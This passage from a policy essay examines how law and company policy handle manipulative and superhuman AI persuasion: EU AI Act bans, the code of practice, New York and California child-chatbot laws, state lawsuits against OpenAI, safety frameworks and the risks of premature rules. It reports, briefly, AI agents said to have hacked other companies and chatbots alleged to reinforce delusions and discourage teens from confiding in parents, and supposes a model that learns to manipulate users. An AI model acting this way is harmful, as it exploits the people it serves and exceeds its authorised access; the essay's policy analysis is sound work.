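An experiment could strengthen the authority's case. The adviser would recommend the dismal fund to one group of volunteers and a good fund to a similar group, with both groups investing imaginary money. If both followed the advice equally often, even after seeing how each fund had performed, the funds' merits would seem to have had little influence on their decisions. This would be good evidence of impaired judgment, even if nobody knew how the adviser had caused it. But courts would have reason to hesitate before treating the result as proof of a banned technique, because an honest adviser with an excellent record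 might produce the same result by having earned people's trust.

### What this means for superhuman persuasion

Article 5 sets no limit on how persuasive an AI system may be. A system that out-argues world-champion debaters is legal if it argues openly, uses accurate information and causes no significant harm. The ban therefore works against frauds and exploitative companions that use superhuman persuasion in the weak sense, but it doesn't restrict most political persuasion. That may be the right choice, since a ban on winning arguments would be a bad law. But AI could take over much of a country's political debate without anyone violating Article 5.

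The Act's wording better fits superhuman persuasion in the strong sense. Someone who would accept most claims regardless of the evidence can't make an informed decision, and the Act covers influence that people are aware of but can't resist. The ban also extends beyond text. The Commission discusses virtual reality and devices that read brain activity, so the ban's definitions should accommodate an AI companion with a voice, a face and years of shared history with its user.

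Proving a case against such a persuader would be harder. Anyone can complain to an authority under the Act, but thoroughly convinced victims would see nothing to complain about. If the persuader had changed how people voted and not what they did with their money, the authority would still lack a recognised harm. Its officials, and the judges reviewing their decision, would also be as open to persuasion as everyone else. Claim 5 therefore looks partly right. Today's wording can describe a much stronger persuader, but applying it depends on people who can still recognise manipulation.

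### Nobody seems to have enforced the ban

Both manipulation bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Fines for violating them became possible on 2 August 2025, which was also the deadline for member states to appoint the authorities that enforce the bans. An authority can fine a company up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It can also order the company to correct, withdraw or recall an illegal system, generally within 15 working days, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026). People affected by a banned system can ask a national court to stop it without waiting for an authority to act.

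As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public case of any authority enforcing either manipulation ban. Slow preparation may be one reason. Marcelin (2026) found in *Enforcement of the AI Act* that only eight of the 27 member states were on the Commission's list of national contact points in March 2026, seven months after the deadline.

Authorities can also use older laws against similar products. Italy fined the companion app Replika €5 million under data protection law, partly because of inadequate age checks (Mills, 2026, *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*). The first prominent test of the AI Act does not involve manipulation. In October, Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises AI, was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked other companies.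 Lawyers disputed whether the Act covered the incidents.

The ban may have had an effect despite sixteen months without a known fine, since companies may have quietly dropped manipulative features to avoid becoming the first test case. But outsiders can't tell how often this has happened, and the meaning of terms such as "significant harm" is still unsettled. Advocates of early action need a safeguard that works when the first really dangerous AI persuader appears. If the first serious case reaches the Court of Justice only then, that system could be in use for years before the judges define these terms.

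### What the 2026 amendments changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed other parts of the AI Act but left the wording of both manipulation bans unchanged. It also added two bans to Article 5, which have applied since 2 December 2026 (Abreu Advogados, *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, 2026). One covers AI systems that create realistic sexual images, videos or audio of identifiable people without their consent, and the other covers systems that create child sexual abuse material.

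The new bans are much more concrete than the old ones. In Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, they don't require proof of significant harm or an impaired decision. A company violates them by selling a system made to produce the banned material, or if its system foreseeably and repeatably produces that material and lacks adequate safeguards. Legislators were able to write the rule this way because a fake nude picture is easy to recognise. They could do something similar for persuasion by banning a recognisable practice, such as a companion app claiming it will suffer unless the user pays. Such a rule would be easier to enforce than Article 5(1)(a), but a company could evade it by having the companion use a different form of emotional pressure.

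The Omnibus also shows how quickly legislators can extend the list. The Commission proposed the amending law in November 2025, and it took effect eight months later, which is fast for the EU. In comments collected by the Council of the European Union, Finland warned that adding bans could delay the other amendments, while Ireland supported adding them. Limits on persuasion would probably meet much stronger opposition, since AI companies earn far more from engaging conversation than from fake nudes.

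Responsibility for enforcement is also changing. National authorities are mainly responsible for enforcing Article 5, but the European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* announced stronger powers for the AI Office over certain systems, including some built on general-purpose models and some inside very large online platforms. The AI Office might therefore handle a complaint about a major chatbot. That would reduce delays caused by unprepared national authorities, but anyone who wanted to influence enforcement would have fewer officials to persuade.

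### The code of practice for general-purpose models

Article 5 concerns AI systems that companies sell or use. Another part of the Act requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their most capable general-purpose models, including harm to democratic processes. Companies can show that they meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. The Commission has been able to investigate and penalise the makers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*.

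The 2025 code names "harmful manipulation" as one of four risks that signatories must examine in their most capable models. The others are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control over AI, and cyberattacks. Harmful manipulation means using a model to strategically distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The code gives particular attention to long conversations and to influence that people can't reasonably detect.

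Unlike Article 5, this definition covers beliefs as well as decisions and doesn't require an injured individual. A company assessing its model would have to consider whether a campaign could use it to swing a referendum, even if no individual voter was harmed. The company could also measure how strongly the model changes people's minds without first working out how it does so, which would help in the case of the unexplained adviser.

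The code also requires companies to define levels of risk in advance, based on measurable capabilities, including at least one level that the model has not yet reached. They must plan what they will do as a model approaches these levels, which is close to a trigger clause. For example, a company could promise to withhold a model that moved average opinion by 25 points in a controlled experiment. But the company proposes both the level and the test, so unless the AI Office objects, the company could choose a level that no model will reach for years.

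The code's manipulation provisions also apply only to the most capable models, although small, freely downloadable ones can be very persuasive. The provisions would not cover a campaign that used a small model. To stop such a campaign under Article 5, an authority would have to prove that changing people's votes had caused them significant harm.

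## Other early safeguards in law, company policy and research

The EU tried to define manipulation in general terms. New York and California have instead listed specific things a chatbot may not do to children, such as flatter them or encourage them to keep secrets. The lists should be easier to enforce, but they protect almost no voters.

### Two state laws for children

The New York State Senate's *S. 9051-B* (2026) names twelve "unsafe" chatbot features that companies may not offer to anyone under 18. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. A chatbot may not suggest that it is human or has feelings, imply a personal relationship with the child, flatter them, or ask about their emotions unprompted. It may not bring up health problems or other personal matters that the child mentioned more than twelve hours earlier. It also may not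 present anything as its own opinion or make emotional appeals, even if the child asks what it thinks. The list also covers sexual content and encouragement of self-harm.

The act applies to any generative AI system that holds a continuing conversation, so it covers ChatGPT as well as apps sold as companions. Customer service bots and some others are exempt if they can't talk about anything outside their purpose. The state's attorney general can seek fines of up to $25,000 per violation and ask a court to order the destruction of illegally obtained data and any algorithm trained on it.

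This rule is stronger than the EU's in several ways. The attorney general doesn't have to prove that the chatbot caused significant harm or impaired anyone's decision. New York's definition of deception extends beyond the average child to "credulous and unthinking minors". The attorney general can also add other designs to the list by regulation if they simulate companionship or deceive minors, so New York may not need a new statute if a new kind of companion appears in 2029. This power supports Claim 5, though it doesn't cover adults or persuasion in general.

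Critics think the wording is too broad. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum asked where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins (Levy 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). An earlier draft banned only flattery that took priority over the user's safety, but the final text bans all flattery without defining it, according to *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (Popular AI 2026). A tutoring program that told a 15-year-old her essay had a clever opening might break the law. The state's Business Council warned in a May memo that the bill would effectively ban minors from increasingly essential tools (quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*).

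California's law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September, is more cautious. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that it is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires companies to take "reasonable measures" to stop companion chatbots from doing fourteen things to under-18s. The list overlaps with New York's but bans flattery only when it is excessive and out of proportion. By default, a child can chat for at most an hour at a time and two hours a day, and only a parent can change those limits.

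Most duties under California's law begin in July 2027. The larger companies must also have independent audits, the first by 2029. Public prosecutors can seek up to $15,000 per affected child for an intentional violation. Children who suffer actual harm can also sue, which New York's act doesn't provide for.

Much of this resembles the ballot proposal that OpenAI and Common Sense Media agreed on in January. OpenAI supported the law, and the state Senate gave it final approval 39 to 0. Legislatures can evidently still limit emotional manipulation when the limit protects children and the largest company affected doesn't object. It is unclear whether they could pass a limit that the company opposed.

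California's legislators also defined a "dark pattern" as a design choice that substantially subverts or impairs a user's autonomy, decision-making or choice, which comes close to a definition of manipulation in general. But they banned dark patterns only in the design of safety settings and similar controls, and used the list of fourteen behaviours for the conversation itself. Perhaps they thought a court could recognise a misleading settings screen more easily than a misleading conversation.

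### What the state laws do for adults

California and New York law would give little help to Martin, the imaginary 45-year-old who spent €6,000 on gifts for his companion app. California bans chatbots from asking for gifts framed as necessary to keep the relationship going, which is almost exactly what his app did, but the ban covers only children. For adults, California requires a notice when a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, and a plan for handling talk of suicide. New York has had similar requirements for users of all ages since November 2025, according to Mondaq's *California and New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws*.

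Some adults may get the children's protections by accident. In New York, a company must establish that a user isn't a minor before offering the twelve features, so an adult who refuses an age check should get a chatbot without them. California lets companies skip age checks if they apply the main protections for children to everyone. A company that makes a homework helper might choose this option, but one that sells simulated romance to adults presumably won't.

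Neither law protects public deliberation. A chatbot could give a 17-year-old dozens of facts against a ballot measure in 15 minutes without breaking either law, provided it avoided things like flattery, pleading and claiming the view as its own. California's time limits would still allow eight conversations a day of the length used in the persuasion experiments. The laws may still help future electorates a little, because a child who is 12 now can vote in 2032 and might by then have spent six fewer years treating a chatbot as a friend.

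### Eight lawsuits under older laws

On 14 October 2026, eight states each sued OpenAI in their own courts under consumer protection laws of a kind most states adopted in the 1960s and 1970s. The states argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that people would trust it, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous medical advice (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT encouraged teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discouraged them from sharing it with their parents or friends (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026).

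The eight states suing OpenAI want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards (Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026)). They haven't yet proved their claims. OpenAI replied that it already has protections for children and wants industry-wide policies. A separate group of states, led by New York and California, is investigating how ChatGPT affects children, the elderly and other vulnerable people, according to ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users*.

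The suits are the most encouraging evidence so far for Claim 5. Laws written fifty years ago to ban deceptive business practices were worded broadly enough for a state to bring a case about a chatbot like ChatGPT. The states' theory, that a company wins people's trust and then abuses it, would also apply to a much more persuasive system.

However, such cases are slow, and a national election can easily take place before one is resolved. Forty-two attorneys general took part in litigation against Meta in 2023, but Meta agreed to its $18 billion settlement over children's safety only in August 2026.

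Consumer law also protects people mainly as customers. Someone who argues with a campaign's chatbot has bought nothing, so the law would rarely apply. But if OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as neutral on ballot measures while training it to argue against one of them, a state could sue over the false advertising, and voters would benefit indirectly. The state's case would be much weaker if the company had never promised neutrality.

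### China's draft rules

In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules for AI services that imitate a human personality and form emotional relationships with users. The draft covers adults. It prohibits emotional manipulation that harms users and "emotional traps" that lead them into unreasonable decisions. Companies may not design these services with the goal of addicting users or replacing their relationships with other people, and they must remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

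This would protect individuals more than either American state law does, and Martin would have a good case under it. But the same draft bans content that endangers national security or undermines national unity, and it requires training data to reflect "core socialist values". The regulator that would punish a company whose companion manipulated users already censors the internet. The company would be in trouble if its companion gradually talked users out of the official view of a protest, but probably not if the companion talked them into that view.

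This is one reason to want the public's agreement, as in Claim 1. The Chinese draft might protect lonely people very well and still do nothing to help them judge their government.

### What the AI companies watch for

AI companies can act faster than legislatures and know more about their own models. The largest ones publish safety frameworks, which list dangerous capabilities and describe what the company will do if a model acquires them. OpenAI and Google have moved in opposite directions on persuasion.

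OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four risks, each rated from low to critical. A model at the medium level could write roughly as persuasively as a typical human. A model at the critical level could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interests, which is close to superhuman persuasion in the strong sense. OpenAI promised not to release a model that still rated above medium with safeguards in place. In August 2024, it rated GPT-4o's written persuasion just above the threshold for medium.

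That was a trigger clause of sorts, but the company could repeal it by itself, and did so in April 2025. The revised framework focused on severe harms, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and no longer listed persuasion as a tracked risk. OpenAI said it would address persuasion through its rules for model behavior, its restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

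Six months later, Hackenburg and colleagues began the experiments in which AI beat champion debaters. Under the old framework, a result like that could have forced OpenAI to decide whether its model had risen above medium. A ban on campaign use doesn't force that decision, because it applies the same way however persuasive the model becomes. It also can't stop a campaign from using another company's model, and it wasn't written to restrain OpenAI.

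Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, plausibly causing severe harm. Google must then review whether its safeguards are adequate before releasing the model. The company reported that Gemini 3 Pro, released that November, had not reached the threshold.

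The threshold has no number, so outsiders can't easily tell how close a model is to reaching it. It also has the same weakness as the EU's ban, because a changed referendum result might not count as severe harm. If Google looked mainly for manipulative tactics, it could miss persuasive models, since such tactics made no clear difference on policy questions in its own researchers' experiments.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in its 2025 versions, set thresholds for help with weapons of mass destruction and for automated AI research, but none for persuasion. The company relies more on instructions to the model. The constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 tells the model not to exploit people's psychological weaknesses. It also suggests that if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. This test should catch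 guilt trips and false urgency. It would do less about a system that persuades people by presenting a large number of facts, because the system could disclose that method without discomfort.

These differences matter less in Europe. All three companies signed the EU's code of practice, so they have to examine harmful manipulation in their most capable models whether or not their own frameworks mention it.

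The US federal government has asked for less. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026, *AISN #83*). Duball describes it as a four-point plan focused on independent audits and internal controls (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*), and Mascellino also lists board oversight (2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord does not seem to name persuasion as a concern. A company that promised to monitor its models' capabilities could include persuasion, but no federal agency could penalise it for leaving persuasion out. Londono welcomed the accord as a path towards self-regulation but noted that it left other questions about governing advanced AI unanswered (2026, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative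 Solution*).

### Keeping human weaknesses out of training

A more ambitious idea is to stop AI from learning how to manipulate people. In November 2025, the legal scholar Martin Skladany proposed in the magazine *Noema* keeping data on human weaknesses out of AI training. If this worked, it would protect everyone who talked to a model, including voters, without anyone having to judge individual conversations.

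A developer might begin by removing the obvious material from the training data, such as manuals for high-pressure selling, research on which people fall for which scams, and records of what kept lonely users talking. A regulator could then inspect the data, or test the finished model for knowledge of how to exploit a compulsive gambler.

But knowledge of human weakness is everywhere in human writing. A model can learn about jealousy from *Othello* and about flattery from Jane Austen. People also need AI systems to have this knowledge. A chatbot that comforts a grieving widow has to recognise that she is vulnerable. A warden, the second AI that warns people about manipulation, can't identify a guilt trip if it has had no examples to learn from.

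Even perfect filtering might not achieve much. If a developer rewards a model for changing people's minds, the model could relearn through trial and error how to exploit human weaknesses. In the experiments, neither tailoring messages to individuals nor appealing to fear and guilt seemed to explain why today's systems are persuasive on political questions.

A narrower version looks more practical. Legislators could restrict what companies learn from their own users' conversations, which show which approach worked on which person, without restricting the use of novels and psychology textbooks. California's law already does something like this for children by limiting the use of personal information gathered through the chatbot to purposes such as running the service and keeping users safe. Extending that limit to adults would make it harder for a company to study its customers' weaknesses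 in detail, though models would still learn about human weakness in general from books.

### Slower and shorter political messages

The idea of limiting speed and length comes from the experiment in which AI lost its lead over coached debaters when it had to write at roughly their pace. A law could require any chatbot discussing an upcoming vote to keep its replies to about 50 words and wait about 90 seconds before sending each one. An election commission could check compliance by timing replies and counting words, without having to decide whether a message was manipulative or true.

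The rule would also remain fairly effective as AI improved, which is the point of Claim 5. Future systems may be more persuasive per word, so a cap wouldn't guarantee that humans could keep up. But it would remove the easiest way for a machine to outdo them, whichever model a campaign used.

The strongest objection is that the cap applies to good and bad information alike. A Californian trying to understand a long ballot reasonably wants a full explanation quickly, but an accurate comparison of a housing measure's costs and benefits would arrive in fragments over half an hour. Many people would give up and might vote knowing less than they would have without the cap. American courts might also treat the cap as a restriction on political speech.

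Legislators could reduce this drawback by capping only chatbots that campaigns run, leaving general assistants free to answer at length. But that would exempt the chatbots that reach the most people. As a compromise, legislators might let general assistants answer requests for information at full length and apply the cap once an assistant starts arguing for a side. Somebody would then again have to distinguish informing from arguing, a judgment the cap was supposed to make unnecessary.

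A cap also would not remove the advantage of numbers, so it would work best alongside other measures, such as a right to use an independent warden.

### Which measures reach adult voters

Some American laws do address adults and politics. *Deepfake Laws Fracture as AI Giants Pledge Self-Regulation* (Mills, 2026) reports that more than 30 states had passed laws on AI deepfakes in political advertising by June 2026. The most common requirement is a label, and courts have struck down some of the laws. They cover fabricated images, video and audio, so they would not apply to a chatbot that argues in text. The rules in California and North Dakota that require campaigns to identify their virtual assistants do apply to conversations, but they don't restrict the arguments the assistants make.

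An openly partisan chatbot that wins votes with accurate facts is the hardest case for all these safeguards. Only OpenAI's restrictions on campaigning and a cap on messages would clearly limit it, and OpenAI can change its restrictions at any time.

| Measure | Applies to adults? | Applies to political persuasion? |
|---|---|---|
| New York's 2026 act | Only without an age check | Bars opinions and emotional appeals, allows facts |
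| California's 2026 chatbot law | Mostly no | No |
| Eight-state lawsuits | Yes | Only if a company misled its customers |
| China's draft rules | Yes | Yes, but under state control |
| State deepfake laws | Yes | Fabricated media only |
| Campaign chatbot disclosure | Yes | Requires identification, allows any argument |
| OpenAI's usage restrictions | Yes | Yes, for campaigns using its tools |
| Google DeepMind's threshold | Yes | Only if severe harm is likely |
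| Skladany's proposal | Yes | Probably little effect |
| Caps on speed and length | Yes | Yes, but no legislature has adopted them |

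## The danger of fixing bad rules too soon

Claim 6 is that mistaken early rules will do less harm than waiting. A bad rule's total harm is roughly its yearly harm multiplied by the number of years it lasts. A foolish law that a court blocks within weeks may therefore do less harm than a slightly harmful one that survives for a century. Past rules on information and persuasion include examples of both.

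### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. A society can easily change a technology's course while it is new, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. His example was an early British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was the dust cars threw up from untarred roads. The commissioners could do something about dust, but they could not have foreseen traffic jams and smog with enough confidence to legislate against them.

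Rules have the same problem. After ten years a rule's effects are clearer, but by then companies have designed products around it, officials have built careers on enforcing it, and some businesses may profit from it. So the dilemma is a reason both to act early and to distrust early laws.

Late correction is harder with persuasive AI than it was with cars, because the technology can influence the people who decide whether to change it. But today's legislators may also be focusing on a minor problem, as early car legislators did when they worried about dust. Flattery from companion apps could prove minor compared with a problem nobody has identified yet.

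### Dean Ball's case for waiting

Dean Ball was the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and has since joined OpenAI, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. In a September 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, before that move, he opposed most proposals for regulating AI, even though he put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80 to 90 percent. "Regulation invites path dependency," he said, meaning that early choices limit later ones. He feared that the wrong rules would lock society into a bad arrangement and so bring about the future those rules were meant to prevent.

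Ball's example is AI models that anyone can download. An AI company worth $50 trillion would have dangerous power, and freely available models might prevent this by letting many people build their own systems. A safety rule that discouraged companies from releasing such models could leave a few firms permanently dominant. Ball admits that he may be wrong and that open models may turn out to be terrible. He argues that nobody knows yet whether AI companies will end up like utilities or like Standard Oil, so governments should take small steps now and leave ambitious ones for later.

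Suppose a state required every chatbot that discusses politics to pass a $10 million test. The rule would remove many small manipulative apps, but it might also leave two or three companies supplying most voters' political information.

Ball is also unsure how the technology will develop. Future systems might remember more by rereading very long records of past conversations, or they might keep learning after release by changing their own weights. He thinks rules for the first kind could stay much as they are, while the second would pose a whole new set of risks. A chatbot of the second kind could pass an audit for manipulation in January and by June have learned from its users how to manipulate them.

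He also has doubts about the institutions. He expects AI to change how government itself works, so he sees little point in extending old agencies to cover AI. He also expects teachers' unions, actors and therapists to use any new AI regulator to protect their jobs. Wiblin, the interviewer, summarises the danger as addressing the wrong problem with the wrong tools through the wrong institutions.

Ball considers laws about information especially dangerous. American freedom of information laws can treat an official's questions to a chatbot as public records. He says young staffers get around this by using their personal accounts, so laws meant to open up government lead them to keep part of its work hidden.

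Ball does support acting early when a threat is well defined. Mathematicians know that a powerful enough quantum computer could break much of today's encryption, so he approves of governments adopting new encryption standards before such a computer exists. He also opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks from AI, but supported its milder successor a year later, partly because OpenAI's first reasoning model had convinced him that dangerous abilities were closer.

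Wiblin replied in the interview that a government that waits until a risk is visible may be too late to build the institutions it needs. If it starts early, it can try out a rule and revise it each year. AI is also changing so fast that Ball may never get the clear view he is waiting for.

Having no rules also creates path dependency. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) point out that the United States never properly regulated the markets AI now depends on, such as search engines, app stores and cloud computing. A few companies came to dominate them, which is the kind of outcome Ball fears from regulation.

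Waiting doesn't guarantee better rules either, because a government that has prepared nothing may still act once it is frightened. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), Ball himself complained that the Trump administration had improvised what amounted to a licensing system for the most capable models. It had restricted access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, yet nobody, including the administration, seemed to know what a company had to do to get a licence.

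Ball's argument assumes that people in 2032 will know more about AI than people do now and will reason about it at least as well. The first assumption is probably right, and the second is reasonable for most technologies. The best reply to Ball is that the second may not hold for persuasive AI, which could weaken people's judgment. That reply depends on evidence that public judgment will deteriorate, and so far the evidence points to a gradual decline. Ball's preference for small steps therefore seems right for rules aimed at hypothetical persuaders that could convince almost anyone of anything. But emotional pressure from companion apps is already about as well defined as he asks a threat to be.

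### Wrong target: the popcorn experiment

In 1957 James Vicary, an American market researcher, announced that he had flashed the messages "Eat popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" on a cinema screen in New Jersey, too briefly for the audience to notice. He claimed that popcorn sales had risen by more than half and Coca-Cola sales by 18 percent. The news caused alarm, and broadcasters and advertisers in the United States and Britain soon prohibited the technique. In 1962 Vicary admitted to the trade paper *Advertising Age* that the experiment had been a gimmick, with too little data to mean anything.

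The idea still influences regulation more than sixty years after the admission. The EU's first television directive banned subliminal advertising in 1989, and its current media directive still does. Radel-Cormann (2025) explains in *Prohibited AI practices* that the European Commission draws on this tradition in its guidelines on the AI Act, which include the example of a video with images that flash by too fast for viewers to register.

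Nobody seems to have tried hard to repeal these bans. Advertisers lose almost nothing by obeying them, so the bans do almost no harm each year, however long they last. The indirect harm was greater, because the Commission reused this familiar concept in its first, too narrow draft of the ban on manipulative AI. But after the European Parliament widened that draft, the mistaken idea remained but did not keep out a better one.

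A rule aimed at the wrong target does more harm when it restricts something people use. The EU's restrictions on targeting political advertisements may be an example, because tailoring messages to individuals makes AI only slightly more persuasive. Google and Meta stopped carrying political advertising in the EU in 2025, blaming the regulation that contains those restrictions. Small campaigns lost a cheap way to reach voters, but chatbots can still argue with voters at length.

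### Overreach: American deepfake laws

In September 2024 California banned people from distributing realistic fake audio or video of candidates around election time if it was likely to hurt the candidates' chances. Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies, sued. A federal judge blocked the law about two weeks after the governor signed it, and struck it down in August 2025.

In the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), the judge agreed that deepfakes threaten elections and that California had a compelling reason to act. But he found that the law discriminated by viewpoint, since it punished deepfakes that hurt a candidate but not those that helped one. The law also let almost anyone who received a deepfake sue, even if it hadn't harmed them, and California hadn't shown that less restrictive measures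 would fail. He suggested a narrower law against lies about when, where and how to vote.

As an example of a gentler measure, the judge cited evidence about fact-checking by Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. The limit on AI-generated content therefore fell partly because an AI system could help voters recognise fakes, but that help is reliable only if nobody has slanted the system. Musk's company X had also joined the challenge to a second Californian law, which required social media platforms to remove some election deepfakes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). That law fell because it conflicted with Section 230, a federal law that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post.

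Hawaii's law lasted longer, from July 2024, when the governor signed it, until 30 January 2026, when a federal judge struck it down. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026), the law covered people who recklessly distributed deceptive media despite the risk of "changing the voting behavior of voters". Every campaign tries to change how people vote, so anyone drafting a law on political chatbots should avoid that wording.

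Milder rules can fail in court too. Montana's law only required disclaimers on negative political advertisements with AI-generated content, but in September 2026 a judge found it probably unconstitutional (MediaPost, *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules*, 2026). The rules that make campaigns identify their chatbots may be safer because they apply to praise as well as attacks, but they could face a similar challenge.

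Courts in the United States can evidently undo overreach quickly, though not completely. The injunction against California's first law protects the people who sued, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta*, and others may have kept quiet to avoid a lawsuit. Still, a judge blocked the law after two weeks, so it was hardly locked in.

The First Amendment is much harder to change than any of these laws, and it can block good safeguards as well as bad ones. The California ruling treated the law as a restriction on content partly because it applied to speech about particular topics, such as candidates and ballots. A cap on the length of chatbot messages about an upcoming vote would also apply because of the topic. California would then have to prove that nothing less restrictive would work. The bigger danger in America may therefore be that a careless first law leads to a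 ruling that makes later, better laws harder to defend. (Rulings by trial judges don't bind other courts, but other judges read them.)

In *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology*, Gardner and Cleland (2026) recommend narrow laws against specific kinds of deception, whether or not the deceiver uses AI. They point to a 2019 Texas law that covers only fake videos made to deceive and distributed within 30 days of an election. It remains in force, though nobody has challenged it as seriously as California's law.

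But narrow laws can fail to cover harmful conduct. In January 2024 a consultant arranged robocalls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice told New Hampshire voters to stay at home. Prosecutors charged him under existing laws against voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. A jury acquitted him after his lawyers argued, among other things, that Biden was not a declared candidate on the ballot. Federal regulators did fine him $6 million under rules on disguising a caller's identity.

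### Lost benefit: AI that corrects false beliefs

A rule that makes AI less persuasive also makes it worse at persuading people of the truth. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tested this useful kind of persuasion in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). Each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, then discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo over three exchanges. About a quarter of the believers ended up doubting their theory, and the effect of the conversations lasted a couple of months. A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 claims the AI made as true and one as misleading.

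In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues had people talk to GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The model was about as good at strengthening belief as at weakening it. But when the researchers told it to use only accurate information, it became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. A second conversation that corrected the first also reversed the new beliefs.

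This suggests that requiring accuracy would preserve more of the benefit than limiting persuasiveness. A cap of 50 words per reply would give a chatbot 150 words over three exchanges to answer a believer's evidence, which is probably too few. An accuracy rule would leave the correction intact and remove much of the conspiracy theorist's material. It would work less well for a referendum, because both sides of most policy questions can cite plenty of facts.

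The EU AI Act's duty to mark AI-generated content may already hinder some fact-checking. *Transparency as Architecture* (2026) examined how newsrooms could use AI for fact-checking under this rule. It concludes that nobody can feasibly track which parts of a text came from the machine when editors and an AI system revise it several times. The Act's exemption for tools that merely assist people does not cover such systems. A small fact-checking organisation might decide that using AI isn't worth the legal risk.

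Illinois and Nevada have gone further by prohibiting chatbots from providing mental health services. Ball calls this "ugly interest group politics" because the laws protect therapists from competition. That seems too harsh, given that chatbots have given dangerous advice to suicidal people. But the laws could deny help to someone who can't afford a therapist.

Lost benefits are hard to recover because the people who would gain from repeal rarely know it. Licensed therapists know that the Illinois law protects their business, and they can organise to defend it, but a person whom a chatbot would have helped can't know that. The problem is worse with false beliefs, because someone who would have given up a conspiracy theory after talking to a chatbot still believes it and won't complain that a law prevented the conversation.

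### Frozen values

Wei Dai, who argued that persuaders are easier to train than defenders, also worries that people who fear manipulation may ask their AI assistants to keep their values from changing. But people can't reliably tell moral progress from value drift, in which their values change for bad reasons, because both feel like being convinced by a good argument. An assistant could tell them apart only with an account of which kinds of moral reasoning lead to the truth, and nobody has worked one out.

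Dai described how such a defence might work. An assistant learns what each of its user's friends would normally say, and treats anything surprising as a sign that an AI has manipulated the friend. Suppose one friend, Priya, thinks for months about how people treat animals and reaches a conclusion nobody expected. Her own assistant warns her that if she mentions it, her friends' assistants may start to block her messages, so she says nothing. If this happens to enough people, the assistants' expectations will determine which moral ideas can spread, and anyone who tries to correct those expectations will look like another attacker.

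Thomas Clarkson would have set off such a filter. In 1785 he entered a Latin essay competition at Cambridge on whether it was right to enslave people against their will. He wanted the prize, but what he read for the essay disturbed him so much that he spent most of his life campaigning against slavery. An assistant trained on his earlier opinions would have detected a sudden, extreme change in his views after a few weeks of intense reading.

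Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, was more optimistic in a discussion with Dai. He argued that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much skill as creating one. If an attacker keeps choosing messages that push someone towards the same conclusion, an equally capable assistant could notice the pattern. He also suggested that people could put off difficult moral questions until the dangerous period was over. Dai answered that a false philosophical argument might fool both the person and the assistant. Postponing moral questions would itself freeze people's values for a while, on the assumption that they could resume developing them later.

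Dai's worry seems weaker when people choose their own protection. If Priya's friends filter her out but her neighbours don't, her idea can still spread and her friends may eventually hear it from someone else. A law that made everyone use the same certified filter would remove that possibility.

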